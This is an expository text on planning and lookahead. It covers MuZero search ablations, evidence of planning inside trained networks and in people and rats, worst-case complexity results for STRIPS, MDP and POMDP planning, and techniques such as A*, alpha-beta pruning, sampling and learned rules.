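MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a world model instead of receiving the rules. It uses search to choose actions while it gathers experience, to calculate the targets that its policy learns to match, and to choose actions after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off separately. They tested MuZero on eight tasks: three Pac-Man and Atari-style video games, three simulated bodies to control, Go on a small board, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full program scores 100%.

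| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to calculate training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Calculating training targets | 68.5% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and choosing actions afterwards | 100% |

Search during training added a median of 43.6 points across tasks, and search afterwards added less than 10. Search after training was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, but made little difference in most of the other tasks.

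When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to a depth of two steps during training, the resulting policies still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search helped in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but lowered performance in a simplified Pac-Man game. The number of simulations mattered more than the depth, though too many also lowered performance in many tasks.

A two-step search can be enough because good estimates can make up for a short horizon, as a good heuristic did in the delivery problem. MuZero learns its estimates, and as they improve with training, each short search draws on the results of earlier ones.

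The quality of the value estimates also limits what search can do. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of concentrating on those the policy favours. Performance collapsed, even when they gave the agent an exact simulator as its world model. In Sokoban, comparing the estimated values of all five available actions was much worse than following the policy without search. This is probably because the value estimates are poor for actions the agent rarely takes, so a search that examines every action will find some bad ones with estimates that are far too high.

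### Planning inside trained networks

A network may still look ahead after its search procedure is switched off. It does many calculations between receiving a position and producing a move, and training could turn some of them into a form of planning.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested a network with no world model or search procedure on Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network was recurrent, meaning it could feed its results back into itself, and it updated its internal state three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new puzzles, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent that used an explicit model to predict what its actions would lead to.

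Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of time, they gave the network up to 10 extra steps of computation before its first move. Its performance on medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. When tested on puzzles with seven boxes after training only on puzzles with four, the main network lost 3.5% of its performance, compared with 34% for I2A.

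Explicit search still solved more of the hardest puzzles, but it took much longer. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours.

If a network does better on a puzzle when given extra time, its computation is still making progress, but not necessarily by comparing possible futures. It might, for example, use the extra steps to spread information about walls and boxes across the board.

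In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained a similar network and examined its internal activity to find out what it was computing. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and another predicted how the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the puzzle, so the network, rather than the probe, had worked out much of the agent's future route.

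But a network may contain information that it never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the internal activity to represent a different plan, and found that they could steer the agent into carrying it out, which is evidence that the plan causes the behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is more qualitative. In some puzzles, it first represented a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route was impossible. It extended its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets in parallel. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra thinking steps, which suggests that the behavioural test had detected real planning.

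In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues applied similar methods to an older version of the Leela networks that *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes. They took difficult puzzles and changed each position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the network's activity for one square at a time from the changed position into its processing of the original one. Copying the activity for the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of immediate move. A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. These results show that the network uses information about a likely continuation, at least in forcing sequences, but not that it compares many continuations as a search program does.

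In a study published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to that word. The experiment shows that a word chosen in advance can shape the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it cannot show how often the model plans.

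### People and other animals

Psychologists can use a person's moves to infer how far ahead that person looks, but they cannot switch the lookahead off. A 2023 study by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions, far too many to check, but it is simple enough to model.

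Their model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and searches ahead from the most promising moves. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive player would. The researchers adjusted the amount of search and the rate of oversights until the model's choices matched those of a particular player. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review published in February 2026 by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, calls the result robust evidence that experts plan more deeply than novices. Experts also overlook fewer patterns, so deeper planning is only part of their advantage. This measure of planning depth depends on the model being roughly right, because a player who recognises a winning pattern at once may look as if they had searched for it.

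The evidence from chess is more divided. In 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they chose a move and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched ahead. The stronger ones were much better at reconstructing positions from memory. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that scrambling the pieces weakened this advantage, and concluded that strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces.

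Later experiments tried to impair search while leaving recognition intact, by limiting the time for each move or making players count backwards. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that both affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts benefit more from search. One proposal is that novices become experts by getting better at search, but that going on to become a grandmaster depends on recognition.

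Strong players also seem to be better at deciding when to search. A study of 12.5 million online games used Stockfish to estimate how much searching deeper would improve the move chosen in each position. Players spent longer on positions where deeper search would help more, and stronger players showed this tendency more strongly. Measuring only average search depth can miss this part of the skill, because a good player may search deeply in a few positions and hardly at all in the rest.

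Rats show signs of lookahead too. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, are each normally active when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells for places further along the possible paths become active in sequence, and these sequences closely match the route it then takes. Like a probe in a neural network, such a recording shows that the animal represents a possible future, but not that its choice depends on that representation.

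Whether planning would help an animal depends on its surroundings. In 2020, Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver simulated prey trying to reach safety while a predator hunted them. They varied the number of obstacles and the number of possible futures the prey could consider, and compared planning with acting from habit. Planning helped little in open spaces, where the prey had nowhere to hide, or in dense clutter, where they saw too little to plan with. It greatly improved survival in landscapes like savannah, with open ground between patches of cover, because the prey could often see the predator from far off and had several hidden routes to choose from. The result comes from a simulation, so it identifies conditions that could favour the evolution of planning but doesn't show that they did.

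### How much search is enough

Robots and other agents with learned world models often run an equally large search before every action. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that search they could do without. The planners in most of its tests generate a few hundred sequences of actions, use the model to predict where each leads, and generate new sequences that resemble the best. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.

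In Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, one planner normally scored 9,000 action sequences in 30 rounds. Its success rate stayed at 96% with only 2,400 sequences in eight rounds. The shorter search chose different actions and moved the block along a different path, so the extra rounds improved the plan's score under the model without making success more likely.

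The amount of search that was sufficient ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search across the planners and tasks that Li and colleagues tested. On Reacher, in which a simulated arm has to reach a target, a planner called LeWM needed 80%. INTACT, which has a learned mapping that already suggests good actions, needed only 3.3%. It succeeded in every Reacher test with this small search, but in only 85% of them with the full search. A longer search with an imperfect model can give worse results, since it has more chances to find a plan that looks good only because of the model's errors.

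### When lookahead adds most

Hamrick and colleagues found that search did not make up for missing experience in unfamiliar mazes. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of the simplified Pac-Man game and moved them to new ones, where lookahead should help most because a learned policy has little experience to draw on. With a learned world model, search brought only slight gains, and performance dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. With an exact simulator the gains were larger, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. All these agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. The estimates that guided the search were also unreliable in the unfamiliar mazes.

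The accuracy of the model matters more as consequences become more distant. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, give an approximate limit on how much return an agent loses by planning with a simplified, learned model:

loss ≲ 2ε/(1 − γ) + p + Cδ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the error from treating different situations as the same, p is the loss from imperfect planning within the model, δ is the model's error in predicting a single step, and C is a constant. A higher discount factor γ gives distant rewards more weight. The formula multiplies δ by 100C when γ is 0.9 and by 10,000C when γ is 0.99. Further search can reduce only p. The formula gives an upper limit, so actual losses may be much smaller.

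Holt and colleagues describe an agent that tries to improve its model of its environment before searching. After each attempt at a task, a language model writes down facts it has learned, such as the location of a hole in the ice. The agent keeps a fact only if it improves predictions when the agent replays the attempt, and then uses the facts it kept to look a few steps ahead. The agent earned more reward than agents that searched without such facts.

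Looking ahead is useful mainly when actions have delayed consequences, since an agent that learns the result of each action immediately can rely on trial and error. In Sokoban, a bad push may look harmless until many moves later, and in Acrobot the reward comes only when the pendulum is upright. But longer delays also give errors in the agent's model more time to accumulate. Go has long delays and an exact model, so the 2,130 Elo points that search added to AlphaGo Zero are probably near the upper end of what lookahead can contribute to a skill.

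## How hard is planning in the worst case?

Looking further ahead takes more computation, and for some planning problems the amount grows too quickly for any computer to handle. Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory their hardest *instances* need. An instance is one case of the problem, such as a delivery round with given roads and parcels, and its size n is roughly the length of its description.

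### Four classes of problem

The classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the van can deliver every parcel within 60 minutes. A program that answers such questions can also find the shortest possible time by trying different limits.

*P* is the class of questions that some algorithm can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Finding the shortest route between two places on a map is in P. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that takes a billion steps per second would finish n³ steps in a millisecond and 2ⁿ steps in about 40 trillion years.

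*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time when given a solution. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives packing a suitcase as an example. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose from n items, but a program can check whether one choice is light enough and useful enough with only addition.

*PSPACE* contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *EXPTIME* contains those that an algorithm can answer in exponential time, where the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a polynomial in n.

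P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. A program can try every possible solution to an NP problem one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it needs only polynomial memory. A program with m bits of memory can pass through only about 2^m different configurations before repeating one, so exponential time is enough for any problem in PSPACE.

Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME are different, so at least one class in this chain must be larger than the one before it. Nobody has proved which class that is. Most researchers believe that all four are different, but even P ≠ PSPACE remains unproven.

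A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, whether or not it belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would prove that P = PSPACE, and hence that P = NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for an EXPTIME-complete problem.

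### Planning when nothing is uncertain

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied one of the simplest standard forms of planning. A state is a list of n facts, each true or false. Every action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true or false before the planner can use it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The planner knows the starting state, and each action has only one possible outcome.

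Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This holds even if every action has at most two preconditions, each requiring a fact to be true, and at most two effects. The actions in the delivery problem are this simple. For example, loading parcel 7 at the mill requires the van and the parcel to be at the mill, and it makes "parcel 7 is in the van" true and "parcel 7 is at the mill" false.

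The proof that the problem lies in PSPACE must cover very long plans. There are 2ⁿ possible states, and any plan that visits the same state twice can be shortened by removing the loop, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. Even so, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs takes at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, about 18 quintillion.

An algorithm with polynomial memory can't store such a plan, but it can find out whether one exists. To test whether N actions or fewer lead from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and tests each half in the same way, until only single actions remain. If N is 2ⁿ, this takes n halvings, and the algorithm only has to remember the halfway points it is currently trying. For 100 facts, that means about 100 halfway points of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits, the length of a short email. The running time, however, could exceed 2^10,000 steps.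 Wentworth's route to Seattle took much less computation to plan because the planner already knew a good halfway point.

Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating computer programs that use polynomial memory into planning problems. The facts describe the program's memory, the actions are its possible steps, and the goal is for it to output "yes". A planner that solved every such problem quickly could therefore be used to find the answer of any of these programs, even one that would run for exponential time.

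Some problems of this form are still easy. With twenty parcels, the delivery problem has 3.3 trillion states, but a van can carry the parcels one at a time, using at most four actions for each. This gives a valid plan of no more than 80 actions, which takes almost no search to find.

Bylander also worked out which restrictions on the actions make planning easier:

| Restriction on the actions | Finding any plan | Finding a plan of at most k actions |
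|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only make facts true | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preconditions only require facts to be true, and each action has one effect | in P | NP-complete |
| No preconditions | in P | NP-complete |
| One precondition per action, and a fixed number of goals | in P | in P |

If actions can only make facts true, each useful action adds at least one new fact. With n facts, the shortest plan therefore has at most n actions. A program can check a plan of that length quickly, so the problem is in NP.

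The table also shows when optimal planning is harder than satisficing planning. In the *blocks world*, a standard test problem, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. It can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Without restrictions on the actions, optimal and satisficing planning are both PSPACE-complete, so accepting a poor plan does not lower the worst-case complexity.

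### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

In a *Markov decision process*, each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and earns a reward. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the best policy can be found in polynomial time if the planner always sees the current state.

For a finite horizon, the planner can work backwards. It finds the best action in each state, and the value of that action, when one step remains. It then uses those values to find the best action when two steps remain, and so on. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it considers at most 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 100 = 1 billion combinations of state, action, next state and time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is P-complete, which suggests that dividing the work among many processors would speed it up only to a limited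 extent.

However, this running time is polynomial in the number of *listed* states. A description with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, so 100 variables give about 10³⁰, and listing them all takes time exponential in n. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) proved that for problems described in this compact way, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if plans may take only a polynomial number of steps. The EXPTIME result means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem, even if P = NP. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) note that the only valid plans may also take exponential space to write down.

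### Planning with hidden information

Often the planner cannot see the whole state. A driver may not know whether a bridge is open, or a robot may have unreliable sensors. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the planner receives limited observations and maintains a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. Its plan must specify an action for every possible series of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million possible series after 20 steps.

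Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the problem's description uses one symbol for each step of the horizon. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) say that, to their knowledge, the complexity is still unknown when the horizon is written as an ordinary number, which takes only four digits for 1,000 steps. They also considered planners that have several models of the world and must do well under the worst of them. These planners sometimes have to choose at random between policies, but the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

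The problem is only NP-complete when the planner gets no observations. The plan is then a fixed sequence of actions, which a program can write down and check. Such a plan may achieve much less than one that responds to observations.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent with only polynomial time and memory for its decisions most likely cannot always follow an optimal policy for a POMDP, even after unlimited precomputation. Training is a form of precomputation, so this limit applies to learned policies as well as planners.

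Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is *undecidable* for an infinite horizon, with or without discounting. No algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every POMDP whether some policy achieves more than a given value. A POMDP has finitely many states but infinitely many possible beliefs, so an algorithm may never rule out that a longer plan would succeed.

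Approximate answers are possible if the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose a planner ignores everything after N steps. According to *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), this changes the return by at most

γ^N · r / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r is the size of the largest reward. If r is 1 and γ is 0.9, a horizon of 88 steps keeps the error below 0.001. If γ is 0.99, it takes 1,146 steps. An algorithm can therefore approximate the discounted value as closely as its user likes by solving a long enough finite problem, though the finite problem may itself take an impractical amount of computation.

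Without discounting, even a rough answer may be impossible to compute. If the agent only has to reach a target, however long it takes, no algorithm can reliably distinguish POMDPs in which the best chance of success is above 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3, as *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains.

### The cost of looking one step further

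The complexity results describe how the cost of planning grows with the size of the problem. It also grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as in the delivery problem. With a branching factor of b, a planner that looks d steps ahead has to check C = b^d sequences, so

d = log C / log b.

With ten times the compute, the planner can look one step further ahead if b = 10, and about 0.65 of a step further if b = 35, which is roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position. The planner also examines shorter sequences on the way, but for b = 10 these add only about 11% to the total.

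| Sequences checked | Depth if b = 10 | Depth if b = 35 | Depth if b = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| A billion | 9.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| A trillion | 12.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 |

If available compute doubled every two years, a planner with a branching factor of 35 could search one step deeper about every ten years. Reducing the branching factor can help much more. If the planner could safely ignore all but six of the 35 actions at each step, it could search about twice as deep with the same compute.

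Extra depth may not improve the result in proportion. With discounting, each extra step multiplies the limit on the ignored reward by γ. For γ = 0.9 and b = 10, ten times the compute reduces this limit by only 10%, and halving it takes nearly four million times the compute. The limit falls as a power law in compute, with a very small exponent.

This is an upper limit, and a planner with a good estimate of later rewards can stop much sooner. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) combined a short search with such a learned estimate to steer simulated agents out of danger, and found that a fairly small horizon was enough.

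### Measuring optimisation in bits

Optimisation problems that involve no sequence of actions can be just as expensive. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which counts how small a set of preferred outcomes an optimiser can hit, makes the cost easy to calculate. If a fraction p of all options are at least as good as the one the optimiser found, its *optimisation power* is

log₂(1/p) bits.

Finding the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits, and finding one of the best two takes 9.

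The simplest optimiser draws options at random and keeps the best. If one option in 2^k is good enough, each draw succeeds with probability 2^(−k), so the first success takes 2^k draws on average. That is about a thousand draws for 10 bits, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40. After 2^k draws, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes three times as many draws.

Each extra bit doubles the compute required, so ten times the compute adds about 3.3 bits. The improvement in quality may be even smaller. If the quality of the options follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), an option at the 10-bit level is 3.1 standard deviations above average. The next ten bits add 1.7 standard deviations and the ten after that add 1.2, although each set of ten multiplies the number of draws by about a thousand.

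An optimiser can do far better if partial success gives it information. A lock with twelve dials of ten digits has a trillion combinations, so opening it takes about 40 bits of optimisation. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief needs about half a trillion attempts on average, even without repeating any. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, 120 attempts are enough. The number of bits is the same in both cases, because optimisation power measures how rare the result is, not how much work it took.

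### No free lunch

No optimiser can count on such clicks for every objective. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 in their *no-free-lunch theorems*. Suppose there are finitely many options and possible scores, and every way of assigning scores to options is equally likely. Then any two algorithms that never evaluate the same option twice do equally well on average after the same number of evaluations.

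To see why, suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible objectives. Whatever A scores, B and C each score 1 in half of the remaining cases, so knowing A's score doesn't help in choosing which to try next. Every method that checks two options therefore finds a 1 in six of the eight cases. By the same reasoning, averaged over all objectives, a program that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

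The theorem depends on giving every objective equal weight, and nearly all of those objectives are random lists of scores. With 20 yes-or-no choices there are about a million options. If each option either passes or fails, an arbitrary objective takes about a million bits to describe. Fewer than 2^1,001 of the 2^1,048,576 objectives have a description of 1,000 bits or less, so almost none could be stated in words as a task. An optimiser can do well on every objective that people care about, with poor results on the rest offsetting this in the average.

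The theorem is therefore weak evidence against general-purpose optimisation, but it shows that an optimiser needs some assumption about which objectives are likely. Legg and Hutter make such an assumption by giving simpler environments more weight in their measure of intelligence. However, a simple description does not guarantee an easy search, because the suitcase problem takes only a few lines to state and can still be hard to solve.

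### The curse of dimensionality

Many optimisation problems involve setting several numbers at once, such as the temperature, pressure and duration of a chemical process. *Grid search* picks a fixed set of values for each number and tries every combination. With ten values for each, three numbers give 1,000 combinations, ten numbers give 10 billion, and 100 numbers give 10¹⁰⁰. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

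Extra compute refines the grid less as the number of dimensions grows. Ten times as many points make the grid 3.2 times finer in two dimensions, 26% finer in ten and 2.3% finer in 100.

Choosing points more cleverly does not solve the problem in the worst case. If all we know is that the score never changes faster than a certain rate, a narrow peak could be in any region the optimiser has not checked, and the number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Stochastic gradient descent can still train networks with billions of weights because it also uses the slope of the error function, which indicates how to change all the weights at once.

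### Typical instances, approximate answers and structure

A worst-case result implies that some instances become very hard as problems grow, but it does not establish how common those instances are or at what size the difficulty begins. A suitcase problem with 20 items, for example, has about a million possible selections, which a computer can check in well under a second.

Bylander noted that NP-complete problems seemed to be hard only within narrow ranges, and that he had shown in other work that most planning instances can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution. But random instances may not resemble real ones, and some practical problems, including those modern encryption relies on, seem to be hard nearly all the time. Checking a 128-bit key is quick, but for a good cipher nobody knows how to find the key much faster than by trying keys one by one.

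Problems that are equally hard to solve exactly can also differ greatly in how hard they are to approximate. For packing a suitcase, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a selection within 1% of the best possible total usefulness. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver has to find the shortest round trip that visits every place on a list exactly once. If the distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. But if the driver may pass through a place more than once, as real drivers can, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest.

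Limiting the planner to simple policies does not always make planning tractable. *Stationary* policies for a POMDP choose each action from the current observation alone. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value of the best stationary policy only if P = NP.

Some restrictions on the environment make planning easier. Fijalkow and colleagues studied POMDPs in which an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and what it observes. In one example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent has to open the other, using unreliable clues from listening. The tiger doesn't move, so once the agent knows where it is, it never loses track of it. For this class of POMDPs, an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a target to any precision.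 No algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general.

Bylander doubted that restricting a general-purpose planner in such ways was the answer, because a planner limited to problems with guaranteed fast solutions could not represent much of what matters in interesting domains. He expected researchers instead to identify many special kinds of planning problem and find ways to encode each one in a general planner.

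## How do working planners avoid the worst case?

The hardness theorems apply to planners that must handle every instance. Working planners do well on the instances that come up in practice, mostly by exploiting regularities in them, and many accept a good plan rather than the best one. Each technique relies on an assumption about the problem and saves little computation when the assumption fails.

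### Relaxing the constraints

The search algorithm A* keeps a list of the states it has reached. At each step it takes the state with the lowest value of

f = g + h

and adds that state's successors to the list. Here g is the cost of reaching the state and h is a heuristic estimate of the cost from there to the goal. A* stops when the state it takes meets the goal. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the resulting plan is optimal, because every state left on the list could only lead to a plan that costs at least as much.

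Planners can obtain such an estimate by *relaxing* the problem, or dropping some of its constraints. Every plan for the real problem also works in the relaxed one, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. On a street grid, a planner can ignore road closures and just count the blocks to the target. If the target is 20 blocks due east and no roads are closed, a search without a heuristic may visit all 841 junctions within 20 blocks, while A* needs only the 21 on the straight line. General planners often ignore every effect that makes a fact false, so in the relaxed delivery problem, a van that drives from the depot to the mill is then at both places. A program can apply this relaxation to any problem written in PDDL.

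Relaxation works well if the dropped constraints matter little, which is why straight-line distance can be a poor guide in a maze.

For optimal planning, even a very accurate heuristic may not be enough. Suppose a van that holds one parcel at a time has to take 20 parcels from the mill to the harbour. Any order is equally good, so any of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of parcels could be at the harbour partway through an optimal plan. If the heuristic underestimates the number of remaining actions by just one, each of these states appears to lead to a plan slightly shorter than the optimal one, and A* has to examine them all before it can stop. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result that the search can remain exponential even when the heuristic's error is a small constant.

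Satisficing planners can avoid the worst case by accepting plans that may not be optimal. For example, multiplying the heuristic h by 2 makes the search head more directly for the goal, and the plan is still within a factor of two of optimal.

### Pruning in games

In a two-player game, a planner has to allow for the opponent's best reply to each move. *Alpha-beta pruning* skips replies that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a chess program has found that move A guarantees a score of 3. While examining move B, it finds a reply that limits its score to 2. It can drop B, since the opponent's other replies could only make B worse. The program still chooses a move as good as the one it would have chosen after examining every reply.

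How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it always tries the best move first, it checks only about 2b^(d/2) sequences instead of b^d. With 35 moves per position (b) and eight steps (d), that is about 3 million instead of 2.3 trillion. At best, pruning halves the exponent and lets the program search twice as deep with the same compute. In the worst order, it saves nothing. Finding the perfect order would require finding the best moves first, so real programs estimate the order, often from a shallower search.

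### Sampling

When outcomes depend on chance, a planner can work backwards through a list of all states, but the list may be far too long. In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proposed *sparse sampling*, which avoids the full list. It needs a simulator that can start from any state. The planner draws C random outcomes for each of the k available actions, and repeats this from every outcome until it has looked H steps ahead. It then works backwards, averaging over each action's outcomes and choosing the best action at each state.

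This takes about (kC)^H samples, however many states there are. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

The number of samples still grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and 10 outcomes per action, the planner draws 8,000 samples to look three steps ahead and 64 million to look six steps ahead. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the error below 0.001 requires an 88-step horizon, which would take about 10¹¹⁴ samples.

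Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo Zero used, concentrates its samples on promising moves and can usually look much deeper for the same effort. It relies on good moves looking promising fairly early. If the best line starts with a sacrifice that nearly always seems to lose, the search may neglect it for a very long time. In 2007, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed cases in which a popular version of the method can take far longer than checking every sequence of moves.

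### Learned guidance

To combine a short search with a learned estimate of later rewards, Banerjee and colleagues had their simulated agents choose the sequence of actions with the highest value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1)·rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·Q,

where r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the rewards within the horizon and Q is a neural network's estimate of the reward after it. In one of their illustrations, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the horizon, but one of them leads to a puddle just beyond it. The estimate is what makes the planner choose the dry route.

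The formula multiplies any error in Q by γⁿ. Searching further therefore reduces the effect of the error, but the compute required grows exponentially. Better training can reduce the error itself without adding compute to each decision. But the estimate has to be accurate in the states that the search reaches, and MuZero's performance collapsed when its search included actions that MuZero had rarely tried.

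Learning can also identify which decisions need no search. In October 2026, Drexler and colleagues described a system in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, writes a set of rules for each type of planning problem. An ordinary rule must be safe to follow in every way it allows, so the program never has to backtrack on it. A *choose* rule marks a decision where only one option may work, so the program may have to backtrack. Sokoban, for example, needs a *choose* rule for picking which box to push.

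A second copy of the model looks for problems that the rules fail to solve, and the first copy then revises the rules. A separate checker proves that the rules always terminate. Drexler and colleagues show that the length of any run is then at most polynomial in the number of objects. The program only stores the path it is on, while a conventional planner may store exponentially many states. The search can still take exponential time, because k choices with up to B options each allow up to B^k sequences.

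The table compares the learned rules with three general-purpose planners, LAMA, BFWS and Levitron, by how many problems each program solved when given up to 30 minutes per problem.

| Type of problem | Problems | Learned rules | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules need no search | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,034 | 867 | 1,117 |
| Rules need search | 390 | 223 | 234 | 247 | 281 |
| All | 1,890 | 1,709 | 1,268 | 1,114 | 1,398 |

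The learned rules' overall advantage comes entirely from problems where they make search unnecessary. Where search was still needed, they solved fewer problems than any of the three planners, although they did well on some types of problem. In Sokoban, they solved 40 of 90 puzzles in one test set, compared with 41 to 46 for the planners, and 3 of 30 in the other, compared with 22 to 27. The program tries the options at each choice in an arbitrary order, so it probably wastes much of its time on poor ones.

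The comparison also favours the learned rules because the language model had access to the code that generates each type of problem and could practise on examples, while the other planners had no such preparation. But the rules did extend to much larger problems. Most practice problems had at most 65 objects, and the test problems had up to 19,615.

No set of rules of this kind can solve every Sokoban puzzle unless NP = PSPACE, because the rules produce only plans of polynomial length. For the same reason, none can solve the Tower of Hanoi for every number of discs.

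### Splitting a problem into parts

A twelve-step plan with ten options at each step has 10¹² possible sequences. If the problem consists of three independent subproblems of four steps each, a planner can solve them separately by checking only 3 × 10⁴ sequences. At a million sequences per second, that search takes 0.03 seconds instead of eleven and a half days.

The saving shrinks when the subproblems interact. Suppose each part starts in the state where the previous one ended. If there are 10 possible states at each boundary, the planner can search the first part once, and the second and third parts once from each of 10 starting points, keeping only the best way to reach each state. It then checks 10⁴ + 2 × 10 × 10⁴ = 210,000 sequences. With 1,000 possible states at each boundary, it checks about 20 million. If every sequence leads to a different state, the second part has 10⁴ starting points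 and the third has 10⁸, so the planner must again check 10¹² sequences.

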